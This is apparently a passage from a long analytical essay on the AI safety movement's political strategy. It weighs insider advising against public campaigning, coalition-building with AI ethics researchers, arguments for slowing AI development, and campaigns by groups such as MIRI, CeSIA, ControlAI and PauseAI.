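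Reed's account is fully consistent with RAND's work on section 4 of the order, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole order came from one network. It also explains why the order covers fraud, discrimination and workers as well as dangerous models.

### Credit and control

People who took part in these events have reasons to exaggerate their influence. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, a signatory said the letter had succeeded by starting a discussion. Starting a discussion is much easier than securing the six-month pause the letter called for. Organisations that need grants also benefit if donors credit them with changing a government's mind.

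Opponents have the opposite reason to exaggerate, because a hidden network is easier to attack than a popular worry. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* claims that effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. The headline of *Politico*'s investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, goes further than the article's evidence. Senator Young's office told *Politico* that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips. But these offices had a reason to play down the fellows' role.

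Licensing is a good test of the claim that the networks controlled policy. In April 2023 the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott told contacts that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny and Altman both publicly supported licensing. When Alstott testified that September, Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The networks had a detailed proposal, access to Congress and a powerful ally in industry, but Congress did not pass licensing. People close to the networks also disagreed about it. Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

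### Trump and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The model alarmed the Trump administration, which was hostile to people who worry about AI catastrophe. By May, according to The New York Times, the administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, somewhat similar to Britain's approach.

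This supports the view that new AI abilities can make a government act regardless of who its friends are. It is less clear whether the administration would have thought of vetting models on its own, because by then it could copy Britain's institute, which people from the networks had helped build.

The plan also ran into opposition. Trump spoke to his adviser David Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg shortly before he postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He said that America was ahead of China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

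## What did the strategy leave undone?

Before 2023, the organisations working on AI risk did very little to win support from voters, unions or party members. People worried about AI risk had relied for years on private access to politicians, who can easily drop an adviser's idea unless such groups want it too. Three men with the same kind of access spoke to Trump shortly before he postponed his order on AI and cybersecurity. The organisations also made few alliances with researchers who studied the harm AI was already doing, and they rarely discussed in public whether anyone should slow AI down.

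### Public campaigns

CEA's figures show very little spending on outreach, and no sizeable campaign before 2023 seems to have asked ordinary citizens to do anything about AGI. The nearest attempt was probably *Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI made with Stuart Russell in 2017, in which swarms of tiny drones kill politicians and students. Millions of people watched it, but it was about banning autonomous weapons.

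Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the field excluded the public "by design", because its members feared that attention might set off a race to build superintelligence. It adds that the fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But the book had that effect by reaching rich founders such as Musk and Altman, the kind of people advocates wanted to persuade anyway. A campaign aimed at the general public would have been much less likely to lead someone to start another laboratory.

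Finding suitable people was a bigger obstacle than money. The field had a few hundred people, most of whom knew more about research than campaigning. Two per cent of the $114.8 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI risk between 2015 and 2020, or $2.3 million, would have paid four organisers about $115,000 a year each for five years. But Open Philanthropy, the obvious funder, also feared publicity.

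The lack of such a campaign probably did little harm before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A campaign would probably have won few supporters then, because it would have had to warn people about a machine that nobody could show them. The lack of one probably did a good deal of harm afterwards. FLI's pause letter got politicians' attention within weeks in 2023, and experienced organisers with local groups could have turned some of that attention into pressure on Congress.

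### Voters, unions and parties

Only two of Open Philanthropy's first 15 technology fellows went to Congress, which has 535 members. The fellows *Politico* found there in 2023 worked mainly for senators and committees that were already leading on AI. This was a sensible way to improve a bill, but passing one also takes votes from members who have never thought much about AI.

Nobody in the field seems to have built a lasting relationship with a trade union or a local party before 2023. In August 2022, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that AI safety advocates might one day join a coalition with organised labour, anti-tech conservatives, civil libertarians and people who worked on algorithmic fairness.

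One attempt at electoral politics failed. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at FHI and CSET, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. A political group financed by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support him, which paid for a great deal of advertising but could not make up for his lack of a local record. He lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

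The neglect of ordinary politics was probably the most harmful gap. Congress did not pass a licensing law, even though the networks had access to its staff, and Trump could cancel Biden's executive order because no law protected it. Few members of Congress had reason to think their voters would mind either outcome. A larger constituency would have given some members a reason to try to pass a law, though they might still have failed, since Congress often fails to pass popular bills.

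Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape what Congress does about AI. By 2026 the industry had turned up through Leading the Future, a group of political funds that was backed by investors and AI executives and had reported raising more than $75 million. To organise before the industry did, advocates would have had to hire people who understood unions and local parties, and those people would have had to talk about jobs at least as often as extinction.

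### Researchers on present harms

People who study bias, surveillance and other harms from existing AI systems are often called the AI ethics community. Campos and Schiff list many concerns this community may share with people worried about extreme risks, including privacy, manipulation, misinformation, lost jobs and independent auditing. They also report that ethics researchers had unusual success with governments, whose AI documents very often contained long sections on ethics. An alliance with these researchers could have given advocates of work on extreme risks some of the access they were trying to gain through fellowships.

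The lack of an alliance became obvious in 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published a year earlier. In *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

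Raji also thought that licensing would protect the largest companies, because only they could afford to comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most powerful models would raise costs for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and help start-ups that built less dangerous systems. Both arguments are plausible, and which one is right depends on which models the law covers. The two groups were arguing about this in a newspaper when Congress was already discussing licensing. If they had worked on it together in 2020, they might have agreed on a version that smaller companies could accept.

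Some people tried to bring the two groups together. FLI invited the head of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two prominent critics of the industry to Asilomar. In 2021 the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that the two groups could support the same policies for different reasons. These efforts did not produce a working coalition. In September 2023 the ACLU, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held a briefing on Capitol Hill about existing AI's threat to civil rights.

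An alliance would have cost little money but required compromises. Advocates would have had to spend time on problems they considered less important, and Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns that a broad movement may drop the issue of extinction as soon as it has to bargain. Many ethics researchers would have refused to join. But AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present problems, says in its *Position Paper* that it takes long-term risks seriously. It rejects AGI as the sole focus, thinks that ideas such as superintelligence get too much attention when existing models already need governing, and has reservations about effective altruism. A group with these views might have joined an alliance on particular policies, but only if advocates had shared control of the agenda.

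### The goodwill of the laboratories

The most obvious response to a dangerous technology is to build it more slowly. Alexander wrote in 2022 that readers of his posts on AI safety asked him about slowing down more than anything else. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, their answers included "I think somebody else is working on the plan" and "Maybe the plan is a secret."

He compared the situation to one in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to the same community and went to the same parties. He nevertheless thought that safety people should keep their friendship with the laboratories, for these reasons:

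- The companies paid for good safety teams and let them use the latest models. They might stop if safety people tried to obstruct their work.
- Safety research needed recruits, and most potential recruits were students and academics who liked AI. They might come to see safety people as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.
- Friendly companies might agree to useful precautions. One team was trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

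Alexander also worried that public shaming would slow only the companies that responded to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether it was better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, for Facebook to build it in 2044, or for China to build it in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might allow enough progress on safety to change the choice.

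Safety researchers did depend on the AI companies. Those outside could not train models of the same size, and those inside could use the models only with the company's permission. But Alexander described the harm a quarrel with the companies would do and said little about the drawbacks of staying on good terms. Safety researchers who needed a company's approval were badly placed to argue that it should stop. Good relations did not always get them the resources they needed either, and Jan Leike's team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power.

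Some people in the field later took more seriously the harm that helping the laboratories might do. Campos and Schiff write that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the community, closed one of its core programmes because it was unsure whether the programme, which had created opportunities to speed up AI, had done more good than harm.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace, who also led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, answered Alexander and others in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought a "quasi-taboo" had kept people from considering a slowdown, though she said this was only her impression from one part of a large community. She was not sure that slowing AI down would be wise, but her main claim was that people had dismissed it without much thought.

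She saw a double standard in people who had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligent AI, but called it unrealistic to persuade a lot of people not to build a dangerous one. She also objected to the idea that people who asked for slower progress would "defect" against friends in the laboratories. She argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, and that keeping quiet while the other side keeps building is hardly cooperation. If safety people feared that the companies would punish them, she thought they should say so. Even if they had to stay on good terms with the companies, she added, plenty of other people could ask for a slowdown.

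Grace gave examples of valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and some genetic research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. These examples show that restraint is common, but few closely resemble AI. A drug company that can't test one vaccine still has other products, while a company like OpenAI would have to give up most of its business.

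Many of the measures she suggested were fairly ordinary. Laboratories could agree beforehand on when to pause, researchers could publish fewer of their results, and funders could move money to safer kinds of AI. She also guessed that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders would slow AI development a fair amount, so she hadn't given up on persuading elites.

### Was it really a race?

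Grace also doubted that the usual model of an arms race fitted AI. In the usual model, each of two players can build a weapon at a cost of 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. It then pays to build whatever the other player does, as in James Miller's example of the United States and China. Grace added a chance that building by either player destroys everything both of them own. Her rules give one player these average results:

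| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Rival holds back: you hold back, or build | Rival builds: you hold back, or build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, or 9 | −10, or −1 | Always build |
| 50% | 0, or −1 | −10, or −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | 0, or −11 | −10, or −11 | Never build |

In the 50 per cent case, each player wants to build only if the other does, so two players who can talk and check on each other have a good reason to stop together.

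Most AI researchers think the risk is much lower. At 5 per cent, building alone is worth 8 units, and the race looks attractive again. But the model assumes that the destruction of everything is no worse for a player than losing 10 units to a rival. If destruction costs L units instead, building alone is worth

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × L) − 1 = 8.5 − 0.05L.

This is negative when L is more than 170. So someone who thinks extinction is more than 17 times as bad as losing to a rival should hold back if the rival does, even at a risk of 5 per cent.

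Grace also built a more detailed model in which unsafe AGI had a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and half of each player's safety work helped the other. Against a rival that spent nothing on safety, a player still did best by putting everything into safety, even though this meant giving up any chance of finishing first. She said her models were probably not very good, but they do show that someone who accepts the danger can't simply assume that racing is sensible.

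This work would have been cheap to do earlier. For what Open Philanthropy spent on its first technology fellows, it could have paid a group of the same size to study how to verify a pause, which companies the pause should cover, and what researchers should do during it. Dewey thought Open Philanthropy had no very good way to slow AI down, which was a reason to look for one. When FLI called for a six-month pause in 2023, it had little such research to draw on.

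Alexander's fear of losing the companies' goodwill now looks exaggerated. By 2026 Amodei and many employees of AI companies were asking for ways to slow down. The argument had changed by then because models were much more capable, and advocates who demanded a pause in 2018 might well have lost some of their access. But they could have published research on the subject without demanding anything.

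### A community that checks itself

Critics also objected that a small, close-knit group was shaping decisions that affected everybody. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024, *First Monday*) is the fullest study of that group. It examines how the AI safety community sustains itself and decides what to believe, using the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

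They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their example is an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and joins a company that builds language models. The student then reads safety research that other members posted on the same forums. Members spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community continues to influence what outsiders hear about AI.

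This study can show how ideas spread but not that they are wrong. Most academic fields also train their own students and award their own prizes. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their detailed analysis, so they can't say whether it is any more open.

AI safety has fewer outside checks than most fields. Campos and Schiff note that some of its forums publish research without formal peer review, and that nobody can learn from past extinctions which precautions work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems when they built their own intellectual world. Mainstream computer science is not a neutral judge either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing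 the study. They think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in computer science publications.

Some insiders shared these worries. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts about the field's big mistakes, and their main complaints included "being too insular", according to Transformer. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders found it hard to trust the field's stated motives when its actions looked so much like deliberate power-seeking. The interviews took place after ChatGPT came out, so they don't show that many people recognised the problem in time to fix it.

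### Who chose the advisers?

Insularity matters more when members of the group help write laws. Open Philanthropy's advisers, grantees and business contacts had largely chosen one another, and voters could not remove them. *Politico* reported that Muehlhauser was also one of Anthropic's four directors. In 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company Moskovitz ran.

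None of this proves that anyone acted for money. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his own investment into his philanthropy. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

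Venkatasubramanian added that Congress might pay attention to AI only once, so a focus on extinction could use up the chance to deal with anything else. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss catastrophe and other harms at the same time. The breadth of Biden's order supports RAND's side. Congress did not pass a comprehensive law on either group's concerns, so its record is no evidence that one displaced the other.

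Supporters and critics of the fellowships agreed that Washington badly lacked people who understood AI. Zwetsloot said government offices needed such people partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. The shortage explains why offices accepted free help, but it doesn't justify giving one foundation so much say over who provided it.

Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other organisations paid for technology fellows. Venkatasubramanian made a similar point as a criticism, comparing Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and calling it "the same playbook". Most philanthropy works this way, because donors choose their causes without asking the public. If Open Philanthropy's influence was illegitimate for that reason, so was much of what other foundations did in Washington. The laboratories, which were also unelected,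 were making decisions that could affect everyone.

These are fair replies to the charge that Open Philanthropy did something unusual. They are less convincing as a defence of the results, because groups worried about present harms had much less money to place their own people. Levine said that Open Philanthropy already funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. It could have gone further by letting civil rights groups choose some of the fellows. Adding ten such fellows to its first ten in AI would have cost about $1.9 million, and senators would have heard from both sides.

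## Is it better to persuade insiders or the public?

Since 2023, people worried about AI risk have argued openly about whom to persuade. Some want to win over voters, who can press politicians to act, while others prefer to advise a few officials or company staff in private. The campaign group ControlAI approaches legislators one by one and tells them plainly that AI could cause human extinction.

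### Elmore's case for going to the public

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who came from animal advocacy and runs PauseAI US, argued for public campaigning. She thought persuading insiders had been the only practical choice while most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, and that ChatGPT had changed this. YouGov polled American adults in the week after FLI's pause letter and found 58 to 61 per cent support for a pause, depending on the wording. Another research group repeated the poll and found 51 per cent.

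Elmore expected pressure from voters to help both politicians, who have to resist the industry's lobbyists, and insiders. An outside evaluator needs a company's goodwill to test its models, but a company with a bad reputation may want the evaluator's approval. She also counted slow regulation as a benefit. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and a similar requirement would delay AI even if it involved only paperwork.

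She called for a worldwide pause on frontier models until it was safe to continue. She chose this message because it was easy to understand and made companies prove that their products were safe. She admitted that a politician such as Trump might adopt the slogan, causing his opponents to reject it. She also admitted that researchers might keep improving their training methods during a pause, making the first large model afterwards suddenly and unpredictably more capable. One remedy she mentioned was to let the limit on computing power rise on a fixed schedule.

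Three years later, voters had not divided by party as she feared. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June and found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. But the poll only asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and few people would object to an off switch.

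Only about 1 per cent of Americans mention AI when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). A senator can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold but few care much about. Campaigners therefore have less need to change people's minds about AI than to make them care more about it.

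### MIRI gives up on research as its main plan

MIRI, which had once planned to solve the technical problem itself, changed its approach the most. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change", although it would keep supporting some technical research. Its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

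MIRI (2024) said in its communications strategy that it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2008 Yudkowsky had considered it impossible to carry out a plan that needs everyone's agreement, and this plan comes close to needing it. MIRI claimed that it was the most viable path left, but not that it would be easy. Politicians usually work by compromise, and a worldwide shutdown leaves little room for that.

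MIRI also decided to speak candidly by default, hoping to bring its ideas into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming ridiculous. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) listed a book among the projects MIRI was considering. Yudkowsky and Soares published one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025.

The book's title sums up its argument that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. Leaders who believed this would have no reason to race, which would remove the temptation in Miller's prisoner's dilemma. But a politician who thinks the danger is closer to 5 per cent may still want to win, and may dismiss a book that sounds so certain.

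### CeSIA's defence of unseen work

Segerie had been a technical researcher and at first found private policy work a little distasteful, but he defended it in another 2026 essay. He estimated that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work was invisible to outsiders and consisted of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He guessed that perhaps 90 per cent of policy work inside governments was equally hard to see.

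He described how an adviser can gain an official's trust:

1. The adviser asks what the official is working on that month.
2. The adviser helps with it, for example by sending a short note or an introduction, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk.
3. Weeks or months later, the official has a question closer to the adviser's main concern and calls to ask it.
4. The adviser can now explain the danger to somebody who is willing to listen.

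Newcomers often skip to the last step and deliver all their talking points at the first meeting, which Segerie calls the "bazooka". He thinks this can work in a parliament with hundreds of members. It is riskier in a ministry where three or four people who all know each other make the decisions.

CeSIA works mainly with the executive because the French president has a lot of power and the EU has already passed the main law on AI. Segerie would rather brief two or three well-placed officials than the whole French parliament. As an example of CeSIA's results, he says it got questions about whistleblower protection and thresholds for unacceptable risk into the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, which is a small gain that outsiders can check.

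A colleague in French AI policy replied that mistakes in invisible work go uncorrected, because outsiders cannot criticise a bad memo they never see. An adviser who annoys one of the few officials who matter may also make the work harder for everybody else, and advisers who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Segerie accepted part of this criticism, saying he did not know how much credit CeSIA deserved for most of the larger policy successes he had listed.

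### Does working with insiders improve judgement?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research tries to persuade AI companies to take fairly cheap precautions, and argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) that this audience makes him think more carefully. Company staff know a lot about AI and will notice if he bluffs. They also teach him things and give him specific objections to answer. A campaigner who addresses the public has to attract attention, and may do better by sounding confident than by being accurate.

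Shlegeris did not claim that this proved moderates had the right strategy. He accepted that they could become too friendly with AI companies, and he thought working inside one carried substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied that the moderates around Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong. In 2021 one of their best-known forecasts put the median date for AGI around 2050. He thought people had believed it partly because it sounded reasonable to their friends. Another commenter pointed out that people can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs. This is a fair answer, but people who spend every week with the same colleagues find it hard to keep the two separate. A company's engineers will readily correct a visitor's mistake about how models work, but they are much less likely to say that their company should stop building them.

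### ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan

Gabriel Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan, under which ControlAI briefs legislators and asks them to support binding regulation. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), he divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. ControlAI uses advertisements to reach the public, and it sends politicians cold emails before meeting them in person.

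Alfour says persuasion is "literally the easiest step", because legislators who hear about the danger naturally care about staying alive. In his experience, most had never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction. He accuses the AI safety community of spending a decade inventing respectable alternatives to telling legislators about the danger. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and he says the results proved the experts wrong.

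ControlAI says it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had supported the campaign. If every supporter was briefed first, up to three-quarters of those briefed went on to support it. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

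A reader found that only 35 of the supporters were MPs, about 5 per cent of the 650 in the House of Commons. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader searched for statements by five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion that month about the dangers chatbots pose to children and other users.

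The statement was also milder than the campaign's aims and did not ask for a moratorium. It noted that scientists and company heads had called extinction risk a global priority, said superintelligence would endanger security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules on the most powerful systems.

The signatures are still good evidence against the experts who said politicians would refuse to discuss extinction, but weak evidence that persuasion is easy. Politicians who answer a cold email about superintelligence are probably more interested than their colleagues, and signing a statement requires little of them. Another reader argued that passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money would require a much deeper change of mind.

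### Have officials simply not heard the case?

Segerie partly agrees with Alfour. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have never had a basic conversation about these risks. About 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 per cent mentioned existential risk, although around 7 per cent raised some form of loss of control.

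But Segerie thinks one conversation achieves almost nothing. He cites a study in which ten-minute talks on people's doorsteps changed their attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A minister's chief of staff, with 20 other priorities, may need to hear the same message several times from independent people. If Segerie is right, ControlAI's first briefings are a useful start, but their number is a poor measure of how many people have changed their minds.

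Some influential officials know about the danger and still push for their country to lead. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61 per cent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. One respondent still expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat". The respondents were specialists, so the survey doesn't show what an ordinary legislator has heard. Alfour is probably right that most legislators lack information, but telling them about the danger won't be enough if the officials in charge still think their country must win.

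### The three approaches compared

| | Public campaigning | Private advice | Direct Institutional Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually slow, but an alarming event can help | Months to gain trust, then possibly quick results | 112 supporters in little more than a year, but no law |
| Cost | Many people, including cheap volunteers | A few people with unusual skills | Advertising, and staff time for every briefing |
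| Durability | Can survive an election unless the parties divide over it | Often ends when an official leaves | Lasts longer where legislators keep their seats |
| Candour | High, with some pressure to exaggerate | Often low at first | High |
| Measurement | Polls, attendance and votes | Mostly hidden, with a few changes to documents | Briefings and named supporters |

The public route's greatest weakness is that it is slow. PauseAI UK's Joseph Miller told Transformer that he took hope from the campaign against slavery, which combined popular support with work in Parliament. But the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades longer. Campaigners who expect AGI within ten years don't have that long, though they can start with more public agreement than the abolitionists had.

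Private advice can work faster, but governments can undo the results just as fast. Segerie accepts that access to the executive mostly disappears on election day, and adds that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to cooperate until 2028. Laws are harder to undo than executive orders. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office, while European officials who wanted to weaken or delay the AI Act had to change a law. Public support and sympathetic legislators are most useful for passing such laws.

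There is too little information to say which approach is cheapest. MIRI ended 2024 with about two years of reserves, but it was paying for research as well as communication. One reader of Alfour's essay rightly asked how much effort each signature had taken. The field as a whole spends more on studying policy than on advocating it. Segerie cites an estimate that American AI governance has the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. A former director of an advocacy group made the estimate, so he had an interest in showing a shortage of advocates.

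Segerie has moved towards Alfour's position on candour. About ten organisations asked CeSIA to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, although most of the organisations took catastrophic risk seriously, because they feared that naming one would make officials stop reading. CeSIA took two weeks to decide, then refused and sent its own submission. It had previously removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now calls a mistake.

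Public campaigns have problems with honesty too. A critic accused ControlAI of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes in an earlier campaign to serve its real aim of slowing AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. Honesty also requires admitting doubt. Many people in the field think catastrophe is likely enough to justify drastic action but far from certain, so they would have to qualify MIRI's title when repeating it, which makes the message less memorable.

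### Do radical groups help moderates?

Activists call the most confrontational part of a movement its "radical flank". It may help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making their demands look reasonable. It may also hurt them if people blame the whole movement for what a few members do.

Elmore bases the hopeful view on animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute welcomed the meat company Tyson Foods' investment in a clean-meat start-up while the Humane League was running a campaign against Tyson. Other groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, broke into farms to film the animals. Companies had a reason to negotiate with the calmer groups, because refusing could bring worse publicity. This shows that a movement can contain all these groups, but it doesn't show how much the break-ins contributed.

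Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, studied Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. Transformer reports that the public disliked the blockades, and the group said they had failed. But the researchers credited the blockades with drawing much more attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Energy prices in Britain were also rising sharply at the time, so interest in insulation might have grown without the protests.

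The insulation case may not transfer easily to AI. Few people object to insulation, and moderate groups had practical proposals ready. A pause on frontier AI would cost companies a great deal and has powerful opponents. Moderates in AI also depend on the companies for access to models, so they have more to lose from a quarrel than a home insulation charity does.

A radical flank does harm most clearly when it turns to violence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. After an actual attack in 2026, Transformer suggested that the AI safety community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Campaigners cannot control how everyone reacts to hearing that a company may kill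 them, but they can offer frightened people useful, lawful things to do.

### What AI safety leaders want more of

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports what people in the field now want to expand. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that CEA runs for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Among those 59, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033.

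The survey also asked which of 14 kinds of work most needed "significantly more resources". The 58 people who answered could each choose up to three. The most popular group consisted of advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent. The question was about where to add resources, and technical work already received a lot, so respondents may still have thought it important.

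It is a big change for a field that spent less than 3 per cent of its money on dedicated outreach in 2016. But the organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. Some attendees had also read essays by prominent members of the community before they answered the survey. The critic's complaint about those essays concerned a different question, which asked what risks deserved more attention. The organiser replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the essays.

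Segerie uses the survey to support moving money from research to advocacy. The survey supports that change in general, but it doesn't settle whom to persuade. Elmore, Segerie and Alfour could all have chosen "advocacy" and then spent the money on a march, a private memo and a meeting with an MP, respectively.
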